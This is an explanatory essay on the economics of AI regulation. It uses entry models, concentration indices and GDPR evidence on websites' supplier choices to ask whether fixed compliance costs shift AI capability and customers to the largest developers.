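# Fixed compliance costs and whether AI regulation concentrates capability in the largest developers

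## The claim that compliance costs favour large developers

Governments have begun to regulate the companies that build and use artificial intelligence. The European Union has its AI Act, California has a 2025 transparency law called SB 53, and several American states and cities have rules for narrower uses such as hiring software. Obeying these laws costs money because a company may have to write a safety plan, test its systems, keep records, report accidents and answer a regulator's questions. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, divide compliance costs into administrative costs, which are mostly paperwork, and substantive costs, such as the cost of re-engineering a product to meet a standard.

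Many critics of AI regulation argue that compliance costs favour the largest developers. A large company and a small one may have to write much the same safety plan, but the large one has far more sales to pay for it. If enough small companies give up, these critics argue, only a handful of firms will be left developing AI, quite possibly the ones lawmakers most wanted to restrain.

People tend to make this claim in one breath, but it has four steps:

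1. AI rules impose fixed costs, meaning costs that do not grow with a firm's sales or output.
2. Those costs deter small firms from entering the market, or shrink the ones already in it.
3. Capability or customers move to the largest developers.
4. Public oversight of AI suffers, and so does the economy's resilience when an AI system fails.

Any one of these can fail while the others hold, so evidence for one is not evidence for the rest.

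Some compliance costs grow with a firm's business. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study of how far EU rules will spread abroad, notes that companies applying the AI Act's requirements worldwide would probably need extra staff for risk management, monitoring and human oversight. Those staff costs are at least partly variable. Fixed costs can also fall over time. O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI systems to take over much compliance work, including safety tests and transparency reports, though not the physical guarding of a data centre. They suggest laws that take effect only once AI tools can do most of the compliance work, partly to spare startups.

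Even where the fixed cost is real, small firms may pass it on to customers or find it minor next to wages and computing. They may also share it. *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* (Wu and Liu, 2023) proposes "compliance as a service", in which a specialist company learns the rules once and spreads the expense over many startups.

When a small firm fails, its customers don't necessarily move to a large developer. Some will choose another small firm. Others may turn to an open-weight model, whose parameters anybody can download and run without going through its developer. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan write in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that such models are only months behind the best closed ones. A lead that short would make a monopoly hard to sustain.

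Concentration could strengthen or weaken oversight and resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor grant, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), that governments could monitor a handful of powerful developers. They still oppose limiting who may build AI, because attackers who find a flaw in one widely used model can exploit it in every product that runs on it, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Vipra and Korinek write in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) that concentration may bring shared vulnerabilities and regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape rules or their enforcement in their own interest. But they also write that a company without close rivals has less reason to rush out a product and skimp on safety research.

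The later steps can also happen without the earlier ones. A market can become concentrated, with the same consequences for oversight, in a country that has no AI law.

### Fixed and variable costs

Suppose a law requires every AI company to carry out a safety assessment that costs 400,000 dollars. That is 20 per cent of yearly revenue for a firm with revenue of 2 million dollars, but 0.02 per cent for a firm with 2 billion. Now suppose the law instead requires staff to check transactions, at a cost of five cents per dollar of sales. The small firm pays 100,000 dollars and the large one 100 million, which is 5 per cent of revenue for each. The checks cost the large firm 250 times as much as the assessment would, but they don't put the small firm at a relative disadvantage.

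*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites an estimate that complying with the AI Act could cost up to 400,000 euros for some types of system.

Wu and Liu simulate the effect of an extra 400,000 dollars in fixed compliance costs on two companies. Their startup has revenue of 2 million dollars and a gross margin of 40 per cent. It spends 12 per cent of revenue on general expenses, 5 per cent on variable compliance costs and 200,000 dollars on fixed compliance costs, which leaves an operating margin of 13 per cent. When the fixed cost triples to 600,000 dollars, the margin falls to minus 7 per cent. The margin of their "tech giant", which has revenue of only 20 million dollars, falls from 22 to 20 per cent. If it had revenue of 2 billion dollars and the same proportions, the increase would lower its margin by 0.02 of a percentage point.

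These firms are hypothetical. Wu and Liu assumed the tripling and held revenue constant, so the startup cannot raise its prices, change its product or leave an expensive market. The table does show how quickly a fixed cost can eliminate a thin profit.

Wu and Liu also give figures from PerceptIn, the autonomous-driving startup they ran. It spent $344,000 on compliance for an average deployment project and about $150,000 on research and development. The cases they describe come from China, Japan and a European city. Some of the expense arose because rules were missing. In China, the company had to devise its own tests because no testing standard existed. A cost that recurs with every project is also fixed for the project but not for the firm, so a company with fifty projects may pay it many times. Whether such a cost favours large firms depends on how much of the compliance work they can reuse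 across projects.

Fortune's *America’s AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026), an opinion piece, repeats these numbers but departs from their source. It presents the 344,000 dollars as the cost of navigating American rules, and attributes the finding of a fall from 13 to minus 7 per cent to researchers at the Harvard Kennedy School. It also contrasts the 344,000 dollar average with a budget of 10,000 dollars. In Wu and Liu's account, that budget was only for the European pilot, a single project in one city that ended up costing 200,000 dollars, twenty times its budget.

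### Measuring concentration

A market is concentrated when a few firms make most of the sales. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage market shares of all the firms. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. Four firms with 25 per cent each give 4 × 25², or 2,500. Four firms with 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent give 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100, or 3,000. The second total is higher because squaring gives the largest share extra weight.

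When a firm closes, the effect on concentration also depends on where its customers go. If compliance costs force the firm with 10 per cent to close and all its customers move to the market leader, the shares become 50, 30 and 20, and the HHI rises from 3,000 to 3,800. If they all move to the smallest surviving firm instead, the shares become 40, 30 and 30, and the HHI rises only to 3,400. The HHI does not measure the size of the industry. If a law halved every firm's sales, the shares and the index would stay the same, even though the industry would be half its former size.

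A rise in the HHI after a new law is weak evidence that the law caused it, since the market may have been concentrating anyway. Economists often address this with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group under a new rule with the change in a group not under it. Suppose the HHI rises from 2,500 to 3,000 in a country with a new AI law, and from 2,400 to 2,700 over the same years in a similar country without one. The estimated effect of the law is the 500-point rise minus the 300-point rise, or 200 points. This assumes that the index would have changed by the same amount in both countries without the law, which nobody can check directly. It also assumes that the law doesn't affect the comparison country. That is difficult to ensure with software, because companies may decide to sell their EU-compliant product everywhere, a possibility that *The Brussels Effect and Artificial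 Intelligence* examines. The rule then affects firms outside the EU as well, and the estimate will tend to be too small.

### The layers of the AI industry

Computing an HHI requires choosing a market to measure, and the AI industry contains several. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) divides the industry into three layers.

Infrastructure, at the bottom, consists of the chips, the data centres that house them and the software tools for training models. Few developers can afford their own computing clusters, so most rent from a cloud company. Corrigan cites market shares for early 2024 of 31 per cent for Amazon, 24 for Microsoft and 11 for Google. Those three shares alone add 1,658 points to the cloud market's HHI.

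Model providers develop and offer foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that other firms build products on. Training one from scratch takes enormous amounts of data and computing. Vipra and Korinek report an estimated cost of more than $100 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) describe costs of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars for frontier systems and count five to ten US companies working at the frontier. Adapting an existing model to a particular task (fine-tuning) is far cheaper. Developers who start from an open-weight model can skip training from scratch, and Corrigan accordingly finds a wide variety of fine-tuned models on the market.

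The top layer consists of applications, the programs that people and businesses use. Model providers make some of these, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Many others come from downstream firms, which build a product or service on a model they did not train from scratch. A company can span several layers. Google owns data centres, trains models and sells applications. When Corrigan wrote, Anthropic trained models and sold a chatbot but largely depended on other companies' computing.

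"Concentration in AI" can refer to at least two things: how many companies can train a model among the most capable of its day, and how downstream firms divide their spending among suppliers. Either can be concentrated without the other. Suppose that five companies have equally good frontier models, but 80 per cent of downstream spending goes to one of them and 5 per cent to each of the rest. Spending then has an HHI of 6,500, even though capability is evenly spread among the five. The reverse is also possible. A firm whose product sorts invoices may have no use for the most powerful model, so a single company could lead the frontier while thousands of downstream firms bought from a dozen cheaper providers. In 2023, Vipra and Korinek expected something close to this, with very few leaders and intense competition behind them.

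The price of computing largely decides who can train a frontier model, while a downstream firm's choice of supplier depends more on price, quality and the difficulty of switching. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) draws on older economic work on switching costs, in which suppliers spend money to win customers and later charge more to those who cannot easily leave. Regulation can affect either who trains frontier models or which supplier a downstream firm chooses. A duty to test the most powerful models falls on frontier developers, but a duty to assess hiring software for bias may fall on a small downstream firm, which might then prefer a large model provider whose paperwork is already in order. This would narrow the firm's choice of supplier even if the number of frontier developers never changed.

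### Three positions

Some argue that regulation entrenches incumbents. The R Street Institute's *Regulations Can Create the Monopolies They're Meant to Prevent* argues that established firms absorb compliance costs while smaller rivals fail or never start, whatever lawmakers intended. Startup founders voiced the same fear at a New York roundtable held by Axios (2026) and sponsored by the American Innovators Network, which campaigns for "little tech". Some critics go further and accuse Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture.

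Others think the cost of computing concentrates the market whatever the rules. Vipra and Korinek argue that training a leading model costs so much, and serving one more customer so little, that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning one producer can supply it more cheaply than several. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’* Kahn (2026) reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also traces the concentration of economic power to computing. Amodei adds that open models only partly relieve it, because they need computing too.

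The remaining camp holds that thresholds can avoid the harm by lightening or removing a duty below a set size, revenue or amount of training compute (the total number of calculations used to train a model). In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei would require outside testing only for models above a compute threshold. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the approach of India's data protection law, which reserves its heaviest duties for the largest processors of personal data. Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the threshold to companies instead of models, regulating those that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing.

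## What economic models predict about fixed costs and entry

These camps disagree partly about how many firms a market can support when each must pay more to be in it. In economists' standard model of that question, the dollar cost of a rule matters less than its size relative to what a firm already spends to enter.

### Free entry and the number of firms

Suppose *N* identical firms sell the same product. The price is *a* − *bQ*, where *Q* is the total quantity they sell, *a* is the most anyone would pay, and *b* is how fast the price falls as sales rise. Each unit costs *c* to produce. Each firm chooses how much to sell, taking its rivals' quantities as given. Economists call this Cournot competition.

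A firm that sells *q* while its rivals sell *R* earns (*a* − *b*(*q* + *R*) − *c*) × *q* before fixed costs. Its best choice satisfies *a* − *c* − *bR* − 2*bq* = 0. Because the firms are identical, *R* equals (*N* − 1)*q*, and so *q* = (*a* − *c*)/(*b*(*N* + 1)). At that quantity the price exceeds the unit cost by (*a* − *c*)/(*N* + 1). Multiplying this margin by the quantity gives each firm's profit before fixed costs:

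(*a* − *c*)² / (*b*(*N* + 1)²)

An extra firm lowers this figure twice over, because more firms share the profits and they also compete harder. If anyone may enter by paying a fixed cost *F*, firms keep arriving until the profit has fallen to *F*. Setting the two equal gives:

*N* + 1 = (*a* − *c*) / √(*bF*)

A compliance cost *K* that every firm must pay on entry raises the fixed cost from *F* to *F* + *K*. This multiplies *N* + 1 by √(*F*/(*F* + *K*)).

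A company that wants to train a frontier model might face an entry cost of 1 billion dollars. A compliance cost of 10 million dollars raises that by 1 per cent, and *N* + 1 falls by about 0.5 per cent. Where entry costs only 10 million dollars, the same compliance cost doubles the fixed cost, and *N* + 1 falls by about 29 per cent.

The number of firms must be whole, so suppose each market starts with five. The market that is cheap to enter now has room for only three. Its HHI rises from 2,000 to 3,333, the margin over unit cost grows by half, and total sales fall by 10 per cent. In the billion-dollar market all five stay, unless the fifth was covering its fixed cost with 10 million dollars or less to spare. A rule that frontier developers would barely notice could therefore reduce the number of firms that make specialised models or products.

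Many compliance costs recur. A cost of $10 million a year for five years totals $50 million before discounting, which would lower *N* + 1 by 2.4 per cent in the expensive market and by 59 per cent in the cheap one.

Whether a firm has already paid to enter also matters. A company that has spent $1 billion on training cannot get the money back, so it will stay as long as its yearly profit covers the yearly cost of compliance. A newcomer must expect enough profit to cover both training and compliance. A new rule therefore deters entrants more readily than it drives out incumbents, so a count of firms taken soon after a law passes may miss much of its effect.

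### Why foundation models concentrate without regulation

At the frontier, technology accounts for nearly all of the fixed cost *F*. Vipra and Korinek, in a 2024 draft, cite an estimate of $630 million for training Google's Gemini, about three quarters of it for computing. The cost of training the most advanced models had grown by a factor of 3.1 a year on average.

In the entry model, multiplying *F* by 3.1 lowers *N* + 1 by 43 per cent if the market does not grow. A compliance rule would have to cost about twice as much as training the AI model to have the same effect.

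A developer that sells more spreads the training cost over more queries (economies of scale). The same model can also check code, plan a holiday and give health advice, so a developer that already has a general model can enter a new line of business for little more than the price of fine-tuning (economies of scope). A firm that trains a model for that line alone must recover the whole training cost from that line.

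Vertical integration, in which one company controls several stages of production through ownership or exclusive contracts, may add to the advantage. Google designs its own AI chips, and when Vipra and Korinek wrote, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. Both Google and Microsoft had built AI models into their office software. Integration can lower prices by removing a markup at each stage. It can also cut rivals off from computing, data or customers.

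Even so, more developers soon reached the frontier than Vipra and Korinek's first paper had suggested in 2023, when it described OpenAI's GPT-4 as well ahead of the market. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) counted 16 developers whose models ranked above the original GPT-4 in users' votes by November 2024. Elon Musk's company xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

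Korinek and Vipra also report that prices barely covered the cost of answering queries. They compare this to Bertrand competition, in which firms with near-identical products undercut one another until the price reaches the unit cost. The Cournot formula does not describe such a market. With no margin, firms cannot recover a fixed cost. Hviid and Olczak (2015) point out in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that if the products are identical, any positive fixed cost leaves room for only one firm, so adding a compliance cost could hardly concentrate the market further. Korinek and Vipra explain the large number of competitors by saying that companies were racing for rewards they expected later. Their cost analysis is therefore better read as a forecast of where the market will settle than as a description of 2024.

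Leading firms may also choose to raise the fixed cost. John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) developed this idea. Where customers reward quality and firms can buy it by spending on research or advertising, leaders spend more as the market grows, and newcomers have to match them. In the entry model, *N* + 1 roughly triples if the market (measured by (*a* − *c*)²/*b*) grows tenfold and *F* stays the same, but it does not change if the leaders' spending also raises *F* tenfold.

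AI seems to fit Sutton's description. Developers have found that a model's performance improves fairly predictably with training compute, so a company has some idea of what it will gain by spending more. If frontier developers keep raising their budgets, a given compliance cost becomes a smaller fraction of the entry cost every year, but the frontier stays concentrated anyway. In a market where companies don't keep raising their spending, such as invoice-sorting software, the fraction stays the same.

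### Building or renting a model

Most firms that use AI never consider training a frontier model. Their choice is between paying a model provider for each query and running a model of their own, perhaps a small one or a fine-tuned open-weight one. Owning costs more at the outset but less per query, so it pays only above a certain volume:

break-even volume = extra fixed cost of owning / saving per query

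If owning a model costs 2 million dollars more than renting one and saves 0.01 dollars per query, the break-even volume is 200 million queries over the model's life. Suppose a law costs an owner 0.4 million dollars and a renter 0.1 million. The extra cost of owning rises to 2.3 million dollars, and the break-even volume to 230 million queries. Firms that expect between 200 and 230 million queries switch to renting, and the rest choose as before. If owners and renters both paid 0.4 million dollars, the law would not change any firm's choice between owning and renting.

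The ratio matters here too. Running an open-weight model might cost only $0.2 million more than renting, in which case the same law would raise the break-even volume from 20 million to 50 million queries, a much larger proportional increase. A law that treats firms as developers merely because they have fine-tuned someone else's model could push many of them back to renting.

Model providers also have compliance costs and may pass them on to customers. If the rental price in the first example rises by 0.001 dollars per query, owning saves 0.011 dollars per query and the break-even volume drops from 230 million to 209 million queries.

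Falling prices can affect whether firms rent a model or run their own more than compliance costs do. Korinek and Vipra report that OpenAI reduced the cost of generating a given amount of text with its leading models by 92 per cent in less than 20 months. If the cost of running one's own model fell in proportion, the saving per query would shrink from 0.01 to 0.0008 dollars, and the break-even volume would rise from 200 million to 2.5 billion queries with no change in the law. A move towards renting after an AI law takes effect could easily be the result of falling prices rather than the law.

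### Raising rivals' costs

The calculations so far assume that firms take the rules as given, but a firm might also lobby for a costly rule because it would hurt competitors more than itself. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compare this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to drive others out and hopes to recover the money later. A large predator loses more than its victims at first because it sells more. Raising rivals' costs can be profitable immediately, even if the rivals survive. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard that excludes rivals and costs the dominant firm almost nothing. Salop and Scheffman (1987), in *Cost-Raising Strategies*, add that the strategy does not necessarily require market power in the classical sense.

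Their 1983 model has one dominant firm that sets the price and many small rivals that follow it. When a rule raises the small firms' cost of producing another unit, they sell less at any given price and leave more customers to the dominant firm. The dominant firm profits from the rule if the price at which it can sell its original output rises by more than its own average cost. Suppose the rule costs the small firms 10 cents per unit, lets the dominant firm charge 6 cents more, and raises the dominant firm's average cost by 2 cents. The dominant firm then gains 4 cents on every unit. It gains nothing if all its customers would leave at the slightest price increase.

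A fixed compliance cost does not raise the cost of producing another unit, so the small rivals that stay in the market will sell as much as before. It helps the dominant firm only if a rival leaves or never enters. Hviid and Olczak analyse this case and treat compliance costs as typically fixed. They find that a firm can profit from a rise in fixed costs even when it pays as much as its rivals, or more.

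To illustrate this with the entry formula, suppose that (*a* − *c*)²/*b* is 3,600 million dollars. Before fixed costs, a single firm would earn 900 million, two firms would earn 400 million each, and three would earn 225 million each. If the fixed cost is 250 million, two firms enter and each keeps 150 million. Then one of them persuades the government to adopt a rule that raises the fixed cost to 400 million for both. Both firms would now only break even. If the rival leaves, the firm that sought the rule keeps 500 million, more than three times what it kept before. As the only firm, it would earn more than it originally did at any fixed cost below 750 million.

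Hviid and Olczak show that the same logic holds in every Cournot model and in many others, because the profit gained when a rival leaves grows as the number of firms falls. In one version, the firm that lobbies for the rule pushes out a slightly more efficient rival.

The weak point is the assumption that the other firm leaves. Hviid and Olczak reason that a firm planning to exit would not have asked for the rule, so its rival should conclude that the firm that asked intends to stay. A real rival may stay anyway, especially if it has more money. With several rivals, each may wait for another to leave first. Firms that have already sunk their costs may also stay and compete less aggressively, which would raise prices without changing the number of firms.

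The strategy also looks more plausible in some parts of the AI industry than in others because of the sums involved. Driving out a frontier developer would take a rule that costs it hundreds of millions of dollars. A much cheaper rule could drive out small firms, but a frontier developer gains little from the exit of firms that weren't taking its customers. It might gain more from a rule that makes owning a model more expensive than renting one, since some owners would then become its customers.

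### Forces that favour smaller firms

A duty that falls mainly on large firms shifts sales to small ones. Suppose one of five equal firms bears an extra cost per unit equal to 5 per cent of *a* − *c*. In the Cournot model, its market share falls from 20 to about 15 per cent, and the share of each other firm rises to about 21 per cent. If all five bear the cost, their shares stay equal, but the market becomes less profitable and *N* + 1 eventually falls by 5 per cent, so variable compliance costs can also deter entry.

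Exempting firms below a size threshold from the fixed compliance cost *K* restores entry to what it was before the law, but it also gives firms a reason to stay small. If compliance costs 10 million dollars, a firm that could earn 30 million before that cost by growing past the threshold, or 22 million by staying just below it, will stop growing, because growth would leave it with only 20 million.

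Some small firms may break the law because they have too little to lose. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* models a company that complies with India's data protection law if the yearly cost is lower than the penalty it can expect. Compliance costs 100 million rupees. A company that doesn't comply has a 15 per cent chance of losing 3.5 billion rupees in fines and reputational damage. That is an expected loss of 525 million, so the company complies. But a startup worth 200 million rupees can't lose more than that, however large the fine. Its expected loss is only 30 million rupees, so breaking the law is cheaper. The startup stays in the market, but the public doesn't get the protection the law was meant to provide.

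Regulation may also enlarge the market if it persuades wary customers to buy. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), a study in which language models play users, developers and regulators, raises the possibility that compliance becomes a selling point and so recovers much of its cost. The paper mentions this as something its model leaves out, not as a result.

For extra demand to keep the number of firms unchanged after a 10 million dollar rule, the entry formula requires *a* − *c* to rise by 0.5 per cent in the billion-dollar market but by 41 per cent in the 10 million dollar one. Trust could plausibly raise demand enough in the first market, but is very unlikely to do so in the second.

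Shared standards make compliance cheaper. If a common template cut the cost from 10 million to 2 million dollars, *N* + 1 in the cheap market would fall by 9 per cent instead of 29. Software might also lower the cost. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* proposes an "Inspector" program that checks an AI system against the law and a "Mechanic" program that fixes any failures, for instance by correcting a dataset or retraining a model. The paper argues that cheaper compliance would remove a barrier to entry. But the Inspector would need complete and current information about the system's data, logs and intended use for every law that applies. If each firm has to assemble that information, much of the fixed cost remains.

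Some rules could either increase or reduce concentration. Vipra and Korinek discuss applying the existing standards of sectors such as education to the AI systems used there. They concede that this could be onerous and increase concentration. But it could also encourage developers to build systems for one sector, which would weaken the economies of scope that favour general models.

### Models of the AI supply chain

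Economists and computer scientists have begun to model the AI supply chain. Most of this work is about how a model provider and a downstream firm set prices and divide effort, and it takes the number of firms as given.

*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models one provider and two competing downstream firms, such as two makers of AI legal assistants that fine-tune OpenAI's models. The provider sets one price for fine-tuning and another for queries. Each downstream firm chooses how much data to fine-tune on, which determines the quality of its product, and then sets its price. The provider's computing cost and the firms' cost of cleaning data both rise with the square of the data volume.

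Fiercer price competition between the two firms hurts consumers when computing and data are cheap, because the firms cut their prices but also earn less from a better product and so fine-tune less. It benefits consumers when those costs are high. Competition on quality always benefits consumers and moves profit from the downstream firms to the provider. Subsidies for computing also always benefit consumers, but the benefit exceeds the public expense only if costs are low and the subsidy is not too large.

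Adding a fixed compliance cost to this model would not change its prices or qualities, because subtracting a constant from a firm's profit does not alter which choice is most profitable. The cost would matter only if it made a firm leave the market, and firms in this model cannot leave.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, ask who should bear a safety duty. In their economic model, a general-purpose developer invests in the performance and safety of an AI model, and a specialist then adapts it. The law can set a minimum level of safety for either or both. A weak minimum that applies only to the specialist can leave the product less safe than no rule would. One explanation is that the developer can do less if it knows the specialist must make up the difference. Some rules make both firms better off because each can rely on the other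 to do its part, but the full gain requires duties on both. A law that places duties only on the specialist may therefore be bad for safety as well as for small firms.

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* models one vendor and one customer. The vendor must meet a minimum standard of auditability, meaning roughly how well outsiders can check its system, and chooses how much to spend on preventing harm. The customer chooses how closely to monitor the system. Evidence of harm is worth less to a customer that cannot credibly threaten to leave, so high switching costs reduce monitoring. With less risk of getting caught, the vendor meets the auditability standard exactly and prevents less harm.

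In an example with invented numbers, the probability of harm is 37 per cent when a customer can recover only a tenth of its loss by switching vendors, even with evidence, and 27 per cent when it can recover half. Combining the easier switching with strong independent audits reduces the probability to zero. If compliance costs lead firms to rent rather than build, and renting ties them to one vendor, a safety law could weaken one of the checks on that vendor, its customers' ability to leave.

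Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, study how downstream firms become tied to an established developer. A firm gets better at adapting the developer's model the more it uses it, and a rival developer enters in the second period. The established developer can keep its customer by charging little at first, so that the customer builds up experience it would lose by switching. It can also disclose less about its model, because some of that information would help the customer adapt the rival's model.

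Under a law that requires full disclosure, the developer can no longer expect to keep the customer, so it has no reason to charge a low initial fee. The higher fee can reduce early use of the model by more than the disclosure increases it. This problem can disappear if the customer's experience carries over to other models.

These models differ in whether they contain a fixed compliance cost and whether new firms can enter:

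| Model | Firms | Fixed compliance cost | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hviid and Olczak | Any number of rivals, in any industry | Yes | Yes |
| *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* | One company | Yes, paid yearly | No |
| *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* | One vendor, one customer | In effect, since the cost of meeting the standard does not grow with sales | No, though the vendor can decline to sell |
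| Laufer and colleagues | One general developer, one specialist | Not as a separate cost; more safety costs more | No |
| Qian and colleagues | One provider, two downstream firms | No | No |
| Xu and colleagues | Two developers, one downstream firm | No | In an extension, where the rival pays a fixed cost to enter |

None of the AI models combines a fixed compliance cost with free entry. The extension by Xu and colleagues comes closest, since one could add a compliance cost to what the rival developer pays to enter. The prediction that AI rules reduce the number of firms therefore still rests on general theory, and the size of the reduction depends on how compliance costs compare with entry costs in each part of the industry.

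## GDPR and websites' choice of suppliers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the closest precedent for AI laws, and so the best test of this theory. It was passed in April 2016 and has been enforced since 25 May 2018. It covers companies that process the personal data of people in the EU, including foreign companies that target them. Personal data includes the identifiers in cookies, the small files that let a website recognise a returning browser. Companies must limit the data they collect, audit how they handle it, report breaches, and let people see, correct and erase their records. Before GDPR, the maximum fine ranged from 12,000 to 600,000 euros depending on the country. It is now 20 million euros or 4 per cent of worldwide yearly revenue, whichever is higher, so every company with revenue below 500 million euros faces the same maximum of 20 million.

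Most websites use outside suppliers for services such as advertising, visitor statistics and video. GDPR made websites partly responsible for what those suppliers did with visitors' data, so thousands of firms had to decide at the same time which suppliers were worth the new legal risk. A firm choosing a model provider under an AI law may face a similar decision. Researchers could observe websites' choices because a browser opening a page contacts the suppliers' servers, and software can log those contacts.

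GDPR is not an exact parallel for AI regulation because it requires firms to share less data, and dropping suppliers is one way to comply. An AI law that requires testing or documentation does not require firms to use fewer suppliers.

### The week after the deadline

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, followed more than 27,000 websites drawn from the 2,000 most visited sites in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world. Between 23 May and early December 2018, a program opened each homepage 14 times as if from France and recorded every outside supplier the page contacted. The program did not click on any consent notice.

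Just before the deadline, the average website used 14.5 suppliers. A week after it, the average website used 12.4, about 15 per cent fewer. The HHI rose about 17 per cent, from 146 to 171. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), the version published in *Management Science*, gives the same two percentages.

An HHI of 171 would normally indicate a very competitive market. This one is low partly because it treats all kinds of suppliers as one market and each Google product as a separate supplier. Market share is measured as a supplier's share of all the links between websites and suppliers. Google's products together had 28.8 per cent of the links before the deadline and 31.9 per cent a week later. Counted as one firm, Google alone would contribute 829 points to the index before the deadline and 1,018 after. That increase of nearly 190 points is well above the 100-point increase at which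 American regulators start to scrutinise a merger.

The four largest categories of supplier all became more concentrated, advertising most of all:

| Category | Suppliers per site, after one week | HHI before | HHI after one week | Change in HHI by end of 2018 | How often sites kept the leader over a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | −24.1% | 348 | 436 | +6.3% | 98.9% (Google) |
| Hosting | −9.7% | 1,892 | 1,936 | −1.5% | 74.3% (Google) |
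| Audience measurement | −10.9% | 4,116 | 4,355 | −0.2% | 93.5% (Google) |
| Social media | −11.5% | 4,251 | 4,412 | −3.6% | 87.2% (Facebook) |
| All suppliers | −14.4% | 146 | 171 | +0.6% | – |

The last column covers only websites that had used both the leading supplier and a rival and then dropped just one of them. In advertising, 98.9 per cent of those websites kept Google.

Google's and Facebook's market shares rose even though fewer websites used them, because other suppliers lost proportionally more. The share of sites using Google's advertising platform fell from 62.8 to 57.2 per cent, the share using Google Analytics, its visitor-statistics service, from 78.3 to 72.0 per cent, and the share using Facebook from 49.8 to 45.0 per cent. Even so, Johnson and colleagues cite a *Wall Street Journal* analysis suggesting that both companies' revenue grew faster than Europe's digital advertising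 market that year.

Without these two companies, the HHI would have fallen by 6.2 per cent, from 46 to 43. The remaining suppliers' shares became slightly more equal, so the rise in concentration was not a general shift from small suppliers to medium-sized ones. The leader did badly in some minor categories. Taboola, the largest supplier of adverts designed to look like articles, won only 22 per cent of its contests, though there were just 23.

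Concentration also rose more where personal data was probably involved. The HHI rose by 19.3 per cent among suppliers that used cookies or needed to identify visitors, and by 5.6 per cent among other suppliers. In an earlier draft under the same title, Johnson and Shriver (2020) reported increases of 23.8 and 5.0 per cent. The later version gives each supplier the same classification before and after the deadline, so its figures are better to use.

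### The rebound

By the end of 2018 the average website had as many suppliers as before GDPR, and the overall HHI was within 1 per cent of its pre-GDPR level. The main exception was advertising, where websites still used 6.3 per cent fewer suppliers and the HHI was still 6.3 per cent higher. Among suppliers that handled personal data, the HHI had returned to its pre-GDPR level, while among those that did not it was 21.6 per cent higher, reversing the earlier gap between the two groups.

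Johnson and colleagues examine several explanations for the rebound. About 5 per cent of sites adopted a tool for obtaining visitors' consent between the first week and the end of the year, which might have led them to add suppliers again, but this accounts for only roughly 1.4 per cent of the rebound. The use of outside suppliers had also been growing by about 6 per cent a year before GDPR, and if that growth had continued, it would explain about a fifth of the rebound.

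Websites restored only a third of the links they had cut in the first week. Most of the recovery came from new links to suppliers that already existed, perhaps because those suppliers had improved their services or the websites' needs had changed. The smaller suppliers as a group regained their share of the market within months.

Weak enforcement may explain much of what is left. Regulators repeatedly criticised the industry's practices in 2018 and 2019 but imposed no fines for them until the end of 2020. Websites may have cut suppliers in May because they expected penalties, and relaxed when none came. Johnson and colleagues call this speculation, because nobody measured what websites expected.

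Two later events offer a partial test. In August 2020 the trade body IAB Europe retired its old technical standard for recording consent, and websites that adopted the new one had to review their lists of suppliers. By the end of October suppliers per site had fallen by 7 per cent and the HHI had risen from 162 to 186. Then the French regulator, which had fined Google 100 million euros in December, set a deadline of 1 April 2021 for websites to stop loading cookies without consent. Over the four weeks around that date, suppliers per site fell by nearly 4 per cent and the HHI rose from 179 to 190.

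The pattern of 2018 therefore appeared twice more. This time, concentration did not fall back quickly, and the HHI stayed roughly level for at least two months after the French deadline. That is consistent with the first effect having faded for lack of enforcement, although two months is a short time. The 2020 episode is less clear because Google also agreed to join the consent standard for the first time, which alone may have made it easier for websites to keep Google.

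### A larger sample seen from California

Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, studied 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018, using a public archive that scans websites about twice a month. They had a year of scans from before the GDPR deadline, whereas Johnson and colleagues had only one, so they could estimate the existing trend and look for a break in it.

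The study also found a sudden drop in the number of outside domains that websites contacted. The number fell by 7.6 per cent for websites based in the EU with European audiences, and by 2.2 per cent even for websites outside the EU with no European audience, to which GDPR did not apply. The total soon returned to its upward trend, but the number of outside domains that set cookies stayed lower on the websites that GDPR covered.

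Google again lost business but gained market share. Its share rose by about 0.3 percentage points from 29.7 per cent. The HHI rose by 16 points from 951, or 1.7 per cent, and Google's gain accounts for nearly all of the increase. With Google excluded, the HHI showed no clear change.

The increase is a tenth of the 17 per cent that Johnson and colleagues report, but the two percentages are not comparable because Peukert and colleagues treat Google as one firm, which makes their starting HHI more than six times as high. It is better to compare the gains in Google's share, which were 0.3 percentage points in one study and 3.1 in the other.

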